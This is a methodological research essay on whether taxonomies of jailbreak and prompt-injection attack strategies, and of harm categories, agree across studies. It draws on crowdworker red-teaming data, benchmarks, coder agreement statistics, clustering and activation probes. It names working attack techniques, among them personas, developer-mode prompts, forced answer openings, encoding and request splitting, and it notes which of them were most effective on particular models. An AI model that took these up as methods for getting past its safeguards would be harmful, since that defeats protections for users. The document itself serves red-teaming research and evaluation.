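Maple and colleagues have a better case for benchmarks, whose designers can choose attacks with a single clear mechanism and spread them evenly over the leaves. Even then, the rule doesn't by itself make comparisons between categories reliable. Hong and colleagues found that removing a single method could reverse which of two attack categories looked more effective. Version 1.0 of the benchmark is open to the same problem because it has only about one and a half attacks per category.

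When researchers collect attacks rather than design them, giving each attack several labels seems safer, since Damianakis and Psounis find that real attacks usually combine techniques. Researchers can later reduce several labels to one by publishing an order of priority, but they can't recover the missing labels from a list with only one per attack.

### Differences that count against a category

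A category's absence from a list is evidence against it only if the team could have found it. The team must have asked the same kind of question, included that kind of attack and had data in which it would show. Wei's scheme has no place for persuasion because the scheme is about causes. Version 0.7 did not include attacks that escalate over several messages. No list made from prompts could include regenerating answers, because prompts alone don't show when someone does this.

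The absence of persuasion from version 0.7 is harder to justify. Maple and colleagues exclude attacks that depend on social engineering, but by that they mean deceiving people, for instance by phishing. A single message that appeals to a model's sympathy is within their scope, and they searched the literature up to 2025, when Zeng's paper was already well known. None of their four families is about persuasion. The nearest category, deceptive framing, would cover false pretexts but not simple pleading. Giarrusso and colleagues, who also sorted by mechanism, made persuasion one of seven families. This difference counts against treating persuasion as a separate broad strategy, though it might equally reflect a gap in version 0.7.

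The case for treating privileged modes as a separate category is weaker. The sentence-by-sentence coding in JailbreakLens suggests that claiming a privileged mode is a kind of role play. When Rao and colleagues reclassified Wei's attacks, they put "dev mode" at the same level as the evil personas, but this adds only a little evidence because a scheme with five levels has to group many different things together.

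Other lists place translation in different families, and Hong and colleagues split it even within their own list. They put translating a request under obfuscation, and using languages with little training data under ways of exploiting gaps in a model's defences. A split like this within a single list suggests that the category name is too broad and that each part needs to be tested separately.

When lists place the same technique in different families, that casts more doubt on the families than on the technique. Hong and colleagues give splitting a request its own category, called Decomposition, and describe it much as HackAPrompt does. The schemes that list this technique differ only in which family they put it in. It is one of the better-supported entries on any of these lists, while the boundary of a broad category like obfuscation depends on who draws it.

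## Do harm taxonomies agree more than strategy taxonomies?

Separate studies have more reason to agree on harm categories than on strategy categories. Fraud, theft and hate speech had names, and often legal definitions, long before anyone attacked a chatbot, while analysts had to invent many of the strategy categories. Harm categories should also last longer, because people will still want to commit fraud after developers train models to refuse requests in Base64.

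Agreement between harm lists is harder to interpret because two teams that consult the same laws and company rules will write similar lists, whatever their attackers did.

### Harms that crowdworkers went looking for

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to talk to its models and get them to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 38,961 attacks that resulted. The workers saw a few example topics but otherwise chose their own, and the team deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

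The team described the harms in two ways. The first was a set of 20 tags, which the team based on two earlier taxonomies of harm from language models, industry guidelines for content moderation, and a reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. Three reviewers then read each of 1,000 sampled conversations and could give it up to two tags. The Allen Institute for AI's catalogue, *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, lists all 20 tags. Eighteen name a harm, and the other two are "Other" and a tag for invalid attempts.

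The second was a map of the whole collection. The team used one of their models to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, then reduced these lists to two dimensions so that similar conversations would lie close together. They looked for clusters on the map and named them by hand. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a short memo summarising the research, shows about 25 cluster names, including racist language, identity theft, making and smuggling drugs, cheating, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and animal abuse.

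Most of the clusters fit one of the tags, but "harmful health information" doesn't, and "piracy" fits only if it counts as theft. More tags than clusters lack a match. Of the five less common tags the team names, only animal abuse has its own cluster, a small one. The other four are child abuse; self-harm; sexual exploitation and human trafficking; and terrorism and organised crime.

These rare tags probably came from the earlier taxonomies and moderation guidelines, since the attackers seldom tried to elicit those harms. A developer still needs a category for child abuse even if only a handful of attackers ever try to elicit it, so frequency in the data is a poor test of whether a harm category is worth having. Strategy lists differ in this respect, because a strategy category that nobody uses has little purpose.

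A cluster can also reflect the habits of a few busy workers, just as the many versions of DAN inflated role play in collections of posted jailbreaks. About 50 workers produced about 80 per cent of the attacks. One cluster, offensive terms starting with a given letter, resulted mostly from how the team paid workers. Those on one platform earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some reused a template that asked for an insult beginning with a particular letter, changing only the target and the letter.

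The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying or cheating), and bullying and harassment. Much of this is to be expected, since participants were told to elicit obnoxious and offensive remarks. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. The "Other" tag was also common, and Ganguli and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to cover everything. They report how well raters agreed on whether an attack had succeeded (a kappa of only 0.32), but not how well they agreed on the tags.

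### Harms that attackers volunteered

Inie and colleagues didn't ask their interviewees directly about harms, but the interviewees mentioned 14 different ones. The team doesn't claim that the list is complete. The next table matches each harm with the nearest of Anthropic's tags. A match is partial if the tag covers only some of what the interviewees described or describes the harm loosely.

| Harm mentioned in the interviews | Nearest tag | Match |
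|---|---|---|
| Suggestions of self-harm | Self-harm | Close |
| Recipes for drugs | Substance abuse & banned substances | Close |
| Methods of tax evasion | Fraud & deception | Close |
| Phone scams | Fraud & deception | Close |
| Cheating at homework | Non-violent unethical behaviour | Close |
| Leaks of personal information | Soliciting personally identifiable information | Close |
| Bullying on social media | Bullying & harassment | Close |
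| Violent or pornographic content | Adult content, Violence & incitement | Close |
| Ideas for crimes | Several | Partial |
| Spam and targeted phishing | Fraud & deception | Partial |
| Misinformation and overreliance | Conspiracy theories & misinformation | Partial |
| Bias and unequal performance | Discrimination & injustice | Partial |
| Physical harm, for example by a robot under a model's control | Violence & incitement | Partial |
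| Automated hacking | None | None |

Thirteen of the 14 harms from the interviews have at least a partial match among the 18 tags, which is better coverage than most pairs of strategy lists would have. However, only ten of the 18 tags have a counterpart in the interviews, or a few more if "ideas for crimes" counts as a match for theft and vandalism.

The most surprising gap is hate speech and offensive language, which was among the five most common tags. Interviewees did test models for slurs and other toxic language, but several doubted that it was the most serious problem. One thought that preventing offensive output mattered commercially, for example in customer support, but was less convinced that it mattered for deeper reasons. Crowdworkers told to provoke offence and enthusiasts with their own ideas about danger therefore emphasised different harms, even though their lists share many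 names.

The tags also don't record the interview study's two dimensions, the user's intention and who is affected. Self-harm appears under both intended and unintended outcomes. One interviewee, who was testing a counsellor model, described some ordinary problems and the model told him to kill himself. A reviewer using the tags would label that conversation "self-harm", the same label they would give one in which a user asked for methods.

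A red-team collection can hardly include unintended harms, because everyone who contributes to it is trying to make the model misbehave. Unequal performance across groups of people is also hard to find through red-teaming, since it shows up only when someone compares many conversations. The interviewees could talk about such harms because they had also thought about ordinary users.

### A list written from above

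Most harm lists start with a decision about what a model should not do. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents one such list, made for the consortium that later published the jailbreak taxonomy. A small group wrote it over ten weeks, with comments from a larger working group. They interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, 50 safety datasets, 50 research and policy papers and ten sets of company community guidelines. They also refined the categories while writing test prompts.

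A harm qualified for priority if it met at least one of three conditions: countries widely recognise it as illegal, it poses a heightened risk to society, or it poses a heightened risk to individuals. This produced 13 categories. Version 0.5 tests seven of them:

- violent crimes
- non-violent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives
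- suicide and self-harm
- hate

The other six, which had no tests yet, are specialised advice (medical, legal or financial), privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content.

These 13 categories cover most of Anthropic's 18 tags. By a generous reading, 13 tags have a clear counterpart and two, discrimination and misinformation, have a partial one. The other three, animal abuse, bullying and harassment, and non-violent unethical behaviour, have none. The last two were among the five most common tags in the crowdworkers' conversations. They are absent because behaviour such as lying to a friend is usually legal and rarely creates a heightened risk to anyone, so it doesn't meet the conditions.

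The two lists also divide crime differently. One has separate tags for theft, fraud, property crime, banned substances and most weapons, while Vidgen and colleagues put all of these under non-violent crimes. Strategy lists have the same mismatch in granularity, but it causes less trouble here because the broad category has named subcategories, such as theft, property damage and financial crime, that a reader can match to the tags.

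Two of the untested categories match parts of the conversation map that no tag clearly covers. "Specialised advice" includes medical advice, which resembles the harmful health information cluster, and "intellectual property" resembles piracy. This is mild evidence that those harms are worth listing, since the crowdworkers found them without a category to prompt them, but the later team may have known of the earlier results.

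The benchmark's test prompts also represent three kinds of user: a malicious one, a vulnerable one at risk of self-harm, and a typical one who may set off an unsafe answer by accident. These correspond roughly to the interview study's categories of intended harm to others, intended harm to oneself and unintended harm. Leon Derczynski is an author of both papers, so the two teams may have shared the idea rather than reached it independently.

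Comparing only the names of harm categories would miss details in their definitions. Vidgen and colleagues judge the model's answer, not the user's request. An answer "enables" a crime only if it gives information well beyond common knowledge, and an answer that states facts about a violent crime is out of scope. Their rules for overlaps place a sexual crime under sex-related crimes even if it involves violence, or under child sexual exploitation if the victim is under 18. Few strategy lists have rules this definite for separating neighbouring categories, although PIAtlas does.

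### Seventeen other harm lists

Vidgen and colleagues compared their seven tested categories with 17 widely used taxonomies, ten from safety filters and seven from research papers. They report that four taxonomies cover all seven categories, seven lack one, two lack two, one lacks three, one lacks four and one lacks five. Those counts total 16, not 17. A recount of their comparison gives five with full coverage: the filters Llama Guard and ActiveFence, the benchmark HarmBench, a study of companies' acceptable use policies, and the survey *Trustworthy LLMs*.

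Across 17 taxonomies and seven categories, 96 of the 119 possible matches are present, or 81 per cent. The rate is 90 per cent for the research lists and 74 per cent for the filters. Microsoft's filter, for instance, has only four categories (hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm), so it could match all seven only if some categories were read very broadly.

Some of the 96 matches are weak. Three filters that detect toxic language are counted as matching child sexual exploitation, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and self-harm because each has a label called "toxicity". But a polite request for help with tax fraud contains no toxic language to detect. Another 15 matches rest only on a general label such as "illegal activities", "malicious use" or "criminal planning", and the paper notes that broad categories make results hard to interpret. The table below excludes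 both groups.

| Category | Lists with a match (of 17) | Without "toxicity" and general crime labels |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 17 | 14 |
| Hate | 16 | 16 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14 | 11 |
| Non-violent crimes | 14 | 9 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 13 | 7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 11 | 9 |
| Sex-related crimes | 11 | 3 |
| **Total (of 119)** | **96 (81%)** | **69 (58%)** |

Even the last column includes some loose matches. Several of the remaining matches for indiscriminate weapons are categories called "violence" or "physical harm", which people might not think of when they see a request for advice on making nerve gas. One of the three matches for sex-related crimes is a filter's category called "sexual", which would also cover ordinary pornography. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and say that some of their matches are imperfect.

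The four strategy lists compared earlier can be measured in much the same way, starting from one of them. The list from the students' contest in Rome is the fairest choice, because the contest's organisers also read earlier lists before writing their own. It covers ten of the twelve strategies in the earlier table, at least in part. Comparing the other three lists with it on those ten strategies gives 30 possible matches. Of these 30, 22 (73 per cent) are matches, but only 14 (47 per cent) are close ones.

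Harm lists agree slightly more than strategy lists on both standards, by 81 to 73 and by 58 to 47. However, a close match between strategies isn't quite the same as a match that survives the removal of general labels. The team that wrote the harm list also did the mapping, and a stricter mapper could probably erase the difference. Most of the agreement is on a few broad names, and it shrinks quickly when a match requires a category made for that harm.

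The count of 96 matches also leaves out categories that have no counterpart among the seven. Nearly all 17 taxonomies have such categories, including profanity, insults, misinformation, political topics, harassment and stereotyping, and this is where the lists differ most.

### Real kinds of harm or the same rules

One argument that the recurring categories are real is that they also came from people who weren't following a list. The interviewees brought up scams, drugs, self-harm and leaked personal information on their own, and crowdworkers chose most of their own topics. Ganguli and colleagues also note that experts who had tested DALL-E 2, an image generator, reported bias, harassment and misinformation, all of which appear in the conversations with Anthropic's text models. The experts also reported copyright and trademark problems, which the crowdworkers' results don't include. One team's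 taste doesn't explain very well why different people attacking different systems found harassment and misinformation.

Harm taxonomies may agree because they share sources. Anthropic's tags drew on two earlier taxonomies and on moderation guidelines. MLCommons reviewed more than 25 taxonomies and then compared the result with 17, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. The eight disallowed uses in the early study of 78 jailbreaks and the 14 risk categories in the persuasion study came directly from OpenAI's policies. By the earlier argument about copying, a second list from the same source adds little to the first.

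Sometimes the wording of the categories suggests borrowing. BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers about safety, has 14 harm areas, and 13 of them have a counterpart among Anthropic's tags in Ai2's catalogue. One shared area is "non-violent unethical behavior". Two teams could easily both write "self-harm", but they are much less likely to arrive separately at a phrase that describes a harm mainly by what it isn't. BeaverTails also has animal abuse, another uncommon category. A common source seems likely, but I would want an account from the BeaverTails team before calling this a copy.

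The overlap among harm taxonomies fits the habits of online moderation better than it fits criminal law. Sexual assault is a crime in most countries, yet only three of the 17 taxonomies have anything like a specific category for sex-related crimes. Sixteen cover hate speech, which is lawful in many circumstances in the United States. Social media companies have long had teams to deal with hate and self-harm, and ten of the 17 taxonomies come from filters, which companies use for this kind of work.

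The lists differ more where laws and company policies give less guidance. BeaverTails has a category for controversial topics and politics, and an assessment of Chinese language models, also in the Ai2 catalogue, has one for "sensitive topics". Anthropic's tags have neither, and MLCommons limits its elections category to factual errors about how voting works. A better method probably wouldn't remove these differences. People disagree about whether a model's political opinions are a harm at all, and anyone writing a taxonomy has to decide whether to count them as one.

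Agreement also depends on which lists are compared. The catalogue includes OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which names four catastrophic risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Only the weapons category is among the seven that MLCommons tested. Persuasion and autonomy are abilities of a model, so they don't fit naturally in a list of forbidden content. If Vidgen and colleagues had included frameworks like this one among their 17, the agreement would have been lower, because such frameworks classify risks on a different basis.

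### How practitioners choose

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets. They argue that practitioners construct what counts as harmful through their choices of prompts, categories and measures, rather than simply discovering it. The practitioners' backgrounds affected whether they treated red teaming as exploration or classification, and their motives ranged from watching jailbreaks in the wild to filling gaps in regulation.

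Some practitioners built datasets from scratch or from people's interactions with models, while others repurposed existing ones. Reuse could plausibly spread categories, since a team that takes over a labelled dataset will be tempted to keep its labels. Each new benchmark would then seem to confirm the old categories.

Datasets with similar category names can also define harm differently. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four well-known ones. Anthropic's dataset treats the answer that people judged worse of two as harmful. AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial strings, defines harm as a violation of the model's safety constraints, while BeaverTails defines it by whether a jailbreak succeeds and produces unsafe text. HarmBench uses a standard taxonomy based on earlier harm taxonomies and academic frameworks. It is one of the five lists that cover all seven MLCommons categories, and its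 full coverage probably comes at least partly from those earlier sources.

The same paper warns that practitioners' ideas of risk can leave out the context of a conversation and who the user is. It draws on earlier research showing that institutions in the Global North create most AI datasets and that most red-teaming prompts are in English. If so, all the lists could be missing harms that affect people who speak other languages or that depend on local circumstances. Comparing the lists would not reveal these omissions, because the lists would not differ on them.

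## Do the same categories appear when the same attacks are sorted again?

Category lists made from different attacks can differ because the attacks differ. When two people sort the same attacks, any difference between their lists must come from how they read and group the attacks. There are two ways to run this comparison, and they test different things.

In a reliability test, two people separately apply the same codebook. If their labels match, the codebook is clear enough to use. A convergence test measures whether two people build the same categories from the attacks when neither has a codebook.

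People can apply a codebook consistently even if other teams would not arrive at its categories. Suppose a codebook sorted attacks by length, into those under 50 words, those from 50 to 200 and those over 200. Any two people would label almost every attack the same way, but no other team studying attack strategies would come up with these categories. Conversely, two teams might both decide that persuasion deserves a category and then disagree about half the attacks that could belong in it.

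Most published agreement figures for red-team taxonomies, including the kappa of 0.873 from Yu and colleagues, measure reliability. Evidence about convergence is rarer, and the most direct test comes from sociology.

### Six analysts and one transcript

Qualitative researchers disagree about whether separate coding is an important way to ensure rigour. Armstrong and colleagues (1997), in *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, noted that nobody had formally examined the question in an empirical qualitative study. They asked six researchers to identify the themes in the same transcript of a focus group discussion.

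The six agreed closely on the basic themes, but each of them "packaged" the themes differently.

Attack taxonomies seem to follow a similar pattern. For example, several lists use nearly the same words to describe splitting a request into parts, but they put this technique in different families. If techniques correspond to the basic themes and families to their packaging, we would expect from Armstrong and colleagues' result that separate teams will find many of the same techniques but group them differently.

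This comparison is limited because only six people read one transcript, and a focus group is a single conversation that a reader can follow from start to finish. Someone sorting a thousand unrelated attacks has to decide which similarities matter, which probably leaves more room for disagreement, even about the basic techniques.

Some researchers would object to any such test. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* reports a common criticism of agreement formulas, that coders cannot reach objective and impartial agreement, particularly when the categories come from the data. The University of Huddersfield's *Quality and reflexivity*, a guide to a method of coding texts by theme, questions agreement statistics because they assume, at least implicitly, that somebody can judge a coding objectively.

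How much this matters depends on what a taxonomy is for. Inie and colleagues wanted to understand how and why people attack models, and two different ways of grouping the material from the same interviews could both help with that. But if a benchmark reports a success rate for each family of attacks, its results can be compared with other people's only if they define the families the same way.

### One codebook, two labellers

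Damianakis and Psounis published an unusually detailed reliability check for PIAtlas. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled thousands of attack texts. The first author practised on 20 texts, then labelled 300 others without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched at 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques.

These are F1 scores, which are calculated from individual labels rather than whole attacks. The F1 score is twice the number of labels that both sides gave, divided by the total number of labels each side gave, added together. Suppose ten attacks have three techniques each, and the model finds all 30 but adds one wrong technique to each of four attacks. The score is 2 × 30 / (30 + 34), or 0.94, although only six of the ten attacks have identical labels.

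In the real results, agreement was also higher for classes than for techniques. The model and the author gave identical sets of techniques to 56 per cent of the texts and identical sets of classes to 87 per cent. On a measure that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels, agreement was 0.89 for classes and 0.70 for techniques. The authors therefore calculate most of their findings by class, and warn that analyses based on a single technique should allow for noise.

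In most disagreements, the model assigned a class that the author had not. It labelled 110 of the 300 texts as obfuscation, compared with the author's 100, and 142 as social engineering, compared with 131. It rarely missed a class that the author had found. The model and the author probably applied similar definitions of the categories but set different thresholds, such as how much rewording makes a text obfuscated.

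Damianakis and Psounis used the author's labels to correct their estimates for the whole collection. In their sample from the email contest LLMail-Inject, the share of texts with obfuscation fell from 69 to 63 per cent, and the share with social engineering from 67 to 59 per cent. Obfuscation is still far more common there than in the curated benchmarks, where the corrected share is about 5 per cent.

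They also chose four boundaries in advance where they expected confusion. One was between social engineering, which includes false real-world excuses, and scenario framing, which includes fictional settings. Across all four boundaries, the model and the author chose opposite sides on only two texts. A labeller can evidently tell social engineering from scenario framing, even if merging them would be reasonable.

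No labeller is perfectly consistent, so the model's agreement with itself gives a rough upper limit on how closely labellers can be expected to agree. When it labelled the same 64 texts twice, it assigned identical sets of techniques to 83 per cent of them. It also found slightly fewer techniques when it labelled four or eight texts at a time (3.3 per text) than when it labelled them one at a time (3.5).

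There was only one human annotator, so the scores don't show whether two people working independently would agree. Some models also apply a codebook less well, as GPT-5 did with the taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues.

### What a kappa can hide

Cohen's kappa has the same form as the adjusted Rand index, but uses the share of texts that two labellers label alike:

Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

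Expected agreement is how often the two labellers would match if each kept their own overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two labellers.

The correction for chance makes kappa very sensitive to a few disagreements when nearly everything belongs to one category. In the PIAtlas check, the model labelled 293 of the 300 texts as instruction manipulation and the author labelled 294. They agreed on 299 texts, or 99.7 per cent. Two labellers with those totals would agree on 95.8 per cent of texts by chance, so kappa is 0.92. Two more disagreements, with the same totals, would have left agreement at 99 per cent but lowered kappa to 0.76.

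Kappa can be zero even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two people each label 100 requests, 90 as malware and 10 as phishing, and only one request is labelled phishing by both. They agree on 82 requests, the number expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. This is fair, because they have shown no shared ability to recognise phishing. But someone who knew only the kappa might assume that they disagreed about most of the requests.

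Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) had six language models label a set of harmful requests about computing. Each model read the request alone and chose from 14 categories of cyber-attack, including malware, phishing, keylogging and "other", and a majority vote decided the label. These are harm categories, so the vote tests how well models can sort requests by what the attacker wants. The team then combined 125 requests with 912 attack strategies to produce 114,000 prompts, and each prompt kept the label of its request.

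Malware accounts for 57 per cent of the labelled prompts. The next table shows how often each model voted for the winning label, calculated from the paper's counts. The paper doesn't define these counts, but they seem to be votes for the winning label, because no model's count is higher than a category's final total.

| Model | When malware won | When social engineering won | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
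| Tulu 3 | 98% | 36% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96% | 18% | 72% |
| Ministral 8B | 80% | 100% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 67% | 82% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 54% | 54% |

Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1, which are built on the same base model, nearly always supported malware when it won the vote and seldom supported social engineering. Ministral 8B and Mistral 7B, both from the same company, always or almost always supported social engineering when it won. The six votes therefore provide less evidence than six independent opinions would. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data may give the models correlated biases.

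A single kappa for all 14 categories would be hard to interpret. An overall Fleiss' kappa is an average of the kappas for each category, weighted by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the category's share of all the votes. A category with 57 per cent of the votes has a weight of 0.245, about 25 times the weight of a category with 1 per cent (0.0099). The models could agree very well on a dozen narrow categories and still get an overall kappa near zero if they couldn't agree on what counts as malware.

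Overlapping definitions would explain most of the disagreement behind the low score for malware. The category covers any malicious software designed to disrupt or damage a system or gain unauthorised access to it, which includes many backdoors and keyloggers. A model that labels a keylogger as malware has interpreted the request correctly but chosen a broader category.

High scores on narrow categories can also be misleading. Password cracking and privilege escalation each have 912 prompts in the final collection, and backdoor implantation has 922. Since every request appears with 912 strategies, each of these categories seems to be based on a single request. The strong consensus that Hossain and colleagues report on backdoor implantation and privilege escalation is therefore probably agreement about one request each.

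### Letting a program find the groups

A clustering program can sort attacks without a codebook, so it comes closer to testing convergence. Damianakis and Psounis ran one on 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks. They removed each template's harmful request so the program couldn't group templates by what they asked for. An encoder, a type of language model, then turned each template into a list of numbers, and the program grouped templates with similar lists.

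Encoders normally place texts with similar meanings close together, but two attacks on different subjects can use the same strategy. The team therefore instructed the encoder to "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task." They asked for 33 clusters because 33 of the 34 PIAtlas techniques occur in these templates.

The clusters and the PIAtlas labels had an adjusted mutual information of 0.51, about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Without the instruction, the same encoder scored 0.36. Grouping the templates by source benchmark alone scored 0.40, since people who write a benchmark tend to reuse a few techniques. The clusters therefore recovered some of the taxonomy's structure, but much of that could also be recovered from the source benchmark alone.

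One benchmark, ASB, also raised the score. It supplies nearly 43 per cent of the templates, which are easy to group because they combine five wrappers with 400 tool names. Without ASB, the clusters scored 0.37 and sorting by benchmark scored 0.32, so the clusters' advantage shrank from 0.11 to 0.05.

The authors also counted how often two templates ended up in the same cluster, both for the 33 clusters and for a separate two-dimensional map with ten clusters.

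| Pair of templates | Same cluster, ten-cluster map | Same cluster, 33 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, same techniques | 97.8% | 47.8% |
| Same benchmark, different techniques | 39.3% | 9.3% |
| Different benchmarks, same techniques | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Different benchmarks, different techniques | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Any two templates | 14.9% | 4.8% |

The program clearly detects differences in technique within a benchmark, but it almost never groups pairs of templates from different benchmarks that use the same techniques. On the map, these pairs are even less likely to share a cluster than pairs with different techniques. For example, many templates from ASB and many from TaskTracker and SEP consist mostly of a plain command with some emphasis, but they form separate clusters.

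Damianakis and Psounis argue that because their labels are consistent between runs, the limit must be in the encoder, whose representation of the text still reflects each benchmark's wording and style. This is plausible, but consistent labels don't prove it. Labels for text length would also be consistent, and a program that failed to recover them would not necessarily be at fault. The result could also mean that texts labeled "plain command with emphasis" have little else in common.

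The team chose the number of clusters. They also tried a program that picks the number itself and can leave out texts that fit no cluster. With the instructed encoder, it found two clusters and left out 7 per cent of the templates. Without the instruction, it found four and left out 70 per cent, and with a different encoder it found 16 and left out 81 per cent. These runs give no reason to expect six classes or 34 techniques.

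Hossain and colleagues also used clustering as a check, but they concluded that the result validates their taxonomy. They sorted their harmful requests into 14 clusters, the same number as their categories. Password cracking, privilege escalation and keylogging were each concentrated in one cluster, while malware, social engineering and "other" were spread over several. However, two of the three concentrated categories seem to contain only one request each, and a category with one request can only fall in one cluster.

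### Do the categories match how models behave?

People and clustering programs both sort attacks by their text. A category might also be real in the sense that its attacks work on a model for the same reason.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 kinds of attack to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five openly available models. They recorded each model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to respond. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from those activations whether the attack would succeed.

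On kinds of attack they had seen in training, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time for three of the models and at least 70 per cent for the other two. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The team then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70 per cent, and on some attacks the probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model that, according to the paper, had no safety fine-tuning.

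Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different internal features. Earlier work had suggested, sometimes only implicitly, that successful jailbreaks might share the same features. In that case, a single defence might stop them all, and strategies would differ mostly in wording.

They also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. When they changed a model's activations in the direction that a probe linked with success, it complied with almost twice as many harmful requests, and when they changed them in the opposite direction, it refused more. The probes had therefore found something that influences the model, though it didn't carry over well to unfamiliar attacks.

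These results are a good reason to have more than one category of attack. They are much weaker evidence for any particular set of categories, because the team left out single attacks, not whole families. If a taxonomy's families match the model's behaviour, a probe trained on some role-play attacks should predict the success of another role-play attack better than that of an encoded one. The paper describes transfer as specific to attack families, which points in this direction. But persona and developer-mode prompts, which PIAtlas puts in the same class, were both among the strongest attacks, and an average over ten attacks can't show whether a probe whose training data included one could predict the success of the other.

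The models also differed in which attack worked best. Dictating how the answer must begin was the most effective attack on two models, a developer-mode prompt on a third, a persona on a fourth, and a request written as an encyclopedia article on a fifth. The success rate of the best attack on each model ranged from 14 per cent to over 90 per cent. If researchers grouped attacks only by how models responded, they would probably need different groups for different models, and new groups after each round of safety training.

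Probes could still help decide where the boundaries should go. Damianakis and Psounis say they would merge two of their classes if models processed the relevant parts of the text in a single decision. Someone could train a probe on attacks that use only social engineering and test it on attacks that use only scenario framing. If it predicted attack success about as well on both, that would be a good reason to merge the two classes, even if people can easily tell them apart.

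### Two teams, one collection and a swap

The red-teaming studies still lack a direct test of convergence, in which two teams build codebooks from the same attacks without contact and then exchange them. It could work like this:

1. An organiser draws a sample of attacks from forums, chat logs and contests, including failed attempts and whole conversations, and removes near-copies so that one popular template doesn't dominate.
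2. Each team builds a codebook from half of the sample, without consulting published taxonomies, and records which ones its members already know.
3. Both teams hand in their codebooks, and neither can change them afterwards.
4. In each team, two people who did not write the codebook separately label the other half of the sample with it.
5. The teams swap codebooks, and the same people label the same attacks again.

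The labels from these steps allow several comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Two labellers from one team, same codebook | How consistently people can sort these attacks at all |
| Both teams using team A's codebook | Whether team A's codebook works for outsiders |
| Each team using its own codebook | Convergence |
| Team A using its own codebook and then team B's | How much the codebooks differ when the readers stay the same |

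If two colleagues using the same codebook reach an adjusted score of only 0.7, a score of 0.6 between two separately built codebooks would be impressive.

The scores would be most useful together. If outsiders could apply both codebooks well but the teams had grouped the attacks differently, the categories would be clear but largely a matter of choice. If the teams had grouped the attacks similarly but couldn't use each other's codebooks, the groups would probably be real but poorly defined. Scoring techniques and families separately would also be useful, because the six analysts of the focus group agreed on basic themes but arranged them differently.

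The sample would have to be large, because a technique that appears in 1 per cent of attacks will turn up about three times in 300, which is hardly enough for a team to notice a pattern. Damianakis and Psounis dealt with rare classes by adding 50 extra texts that the model had already assigned to those classes, but an organiser can't do this before the categories exist.

Finding unbiased analysts would be harder. Anyone who works on AI security has heard of role play and prompt injection, so linguists or fraud investigators might be better choices, though they would bring different habits. Language models would be a poor substitute, since they may have been trained on the published lists.

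A much easier step would be for teams that merge separate drafts, as Yu and colleagues did, to publish those drafts. The University of Huddersfield guide describes a common quality check in which team members code a sample separately, then discuss their differences to revise the themes. The discussion improves the codebook, but the revised version doesn't show how far the members agreed at first. The drafts would show this, although colleagues on one project are hardly independent.

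Part of the comparison is possible with existing data. Damianakis and Psounis keep any original technique labels from the datasets they merged alongside their own, so anyone could count how often the two sets of labels group the same attacks together. For some benchmarks, high agreement would mean little because the researchers produced attacks to fit their own categories, as with the five wrappers in ASB.

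LLMail-Inject would be a better test, because people wrote its emails to win a contest rather than to illustrate a category. None of the organisers' three labels (direct instruction, obfuscation and social engineering) obviously covers the structural spoofing that Damianakis and Psounis found in 76 per cent of their sample. Matching the two sets of labels email by email would show which of the organisers' labels those attacks received.
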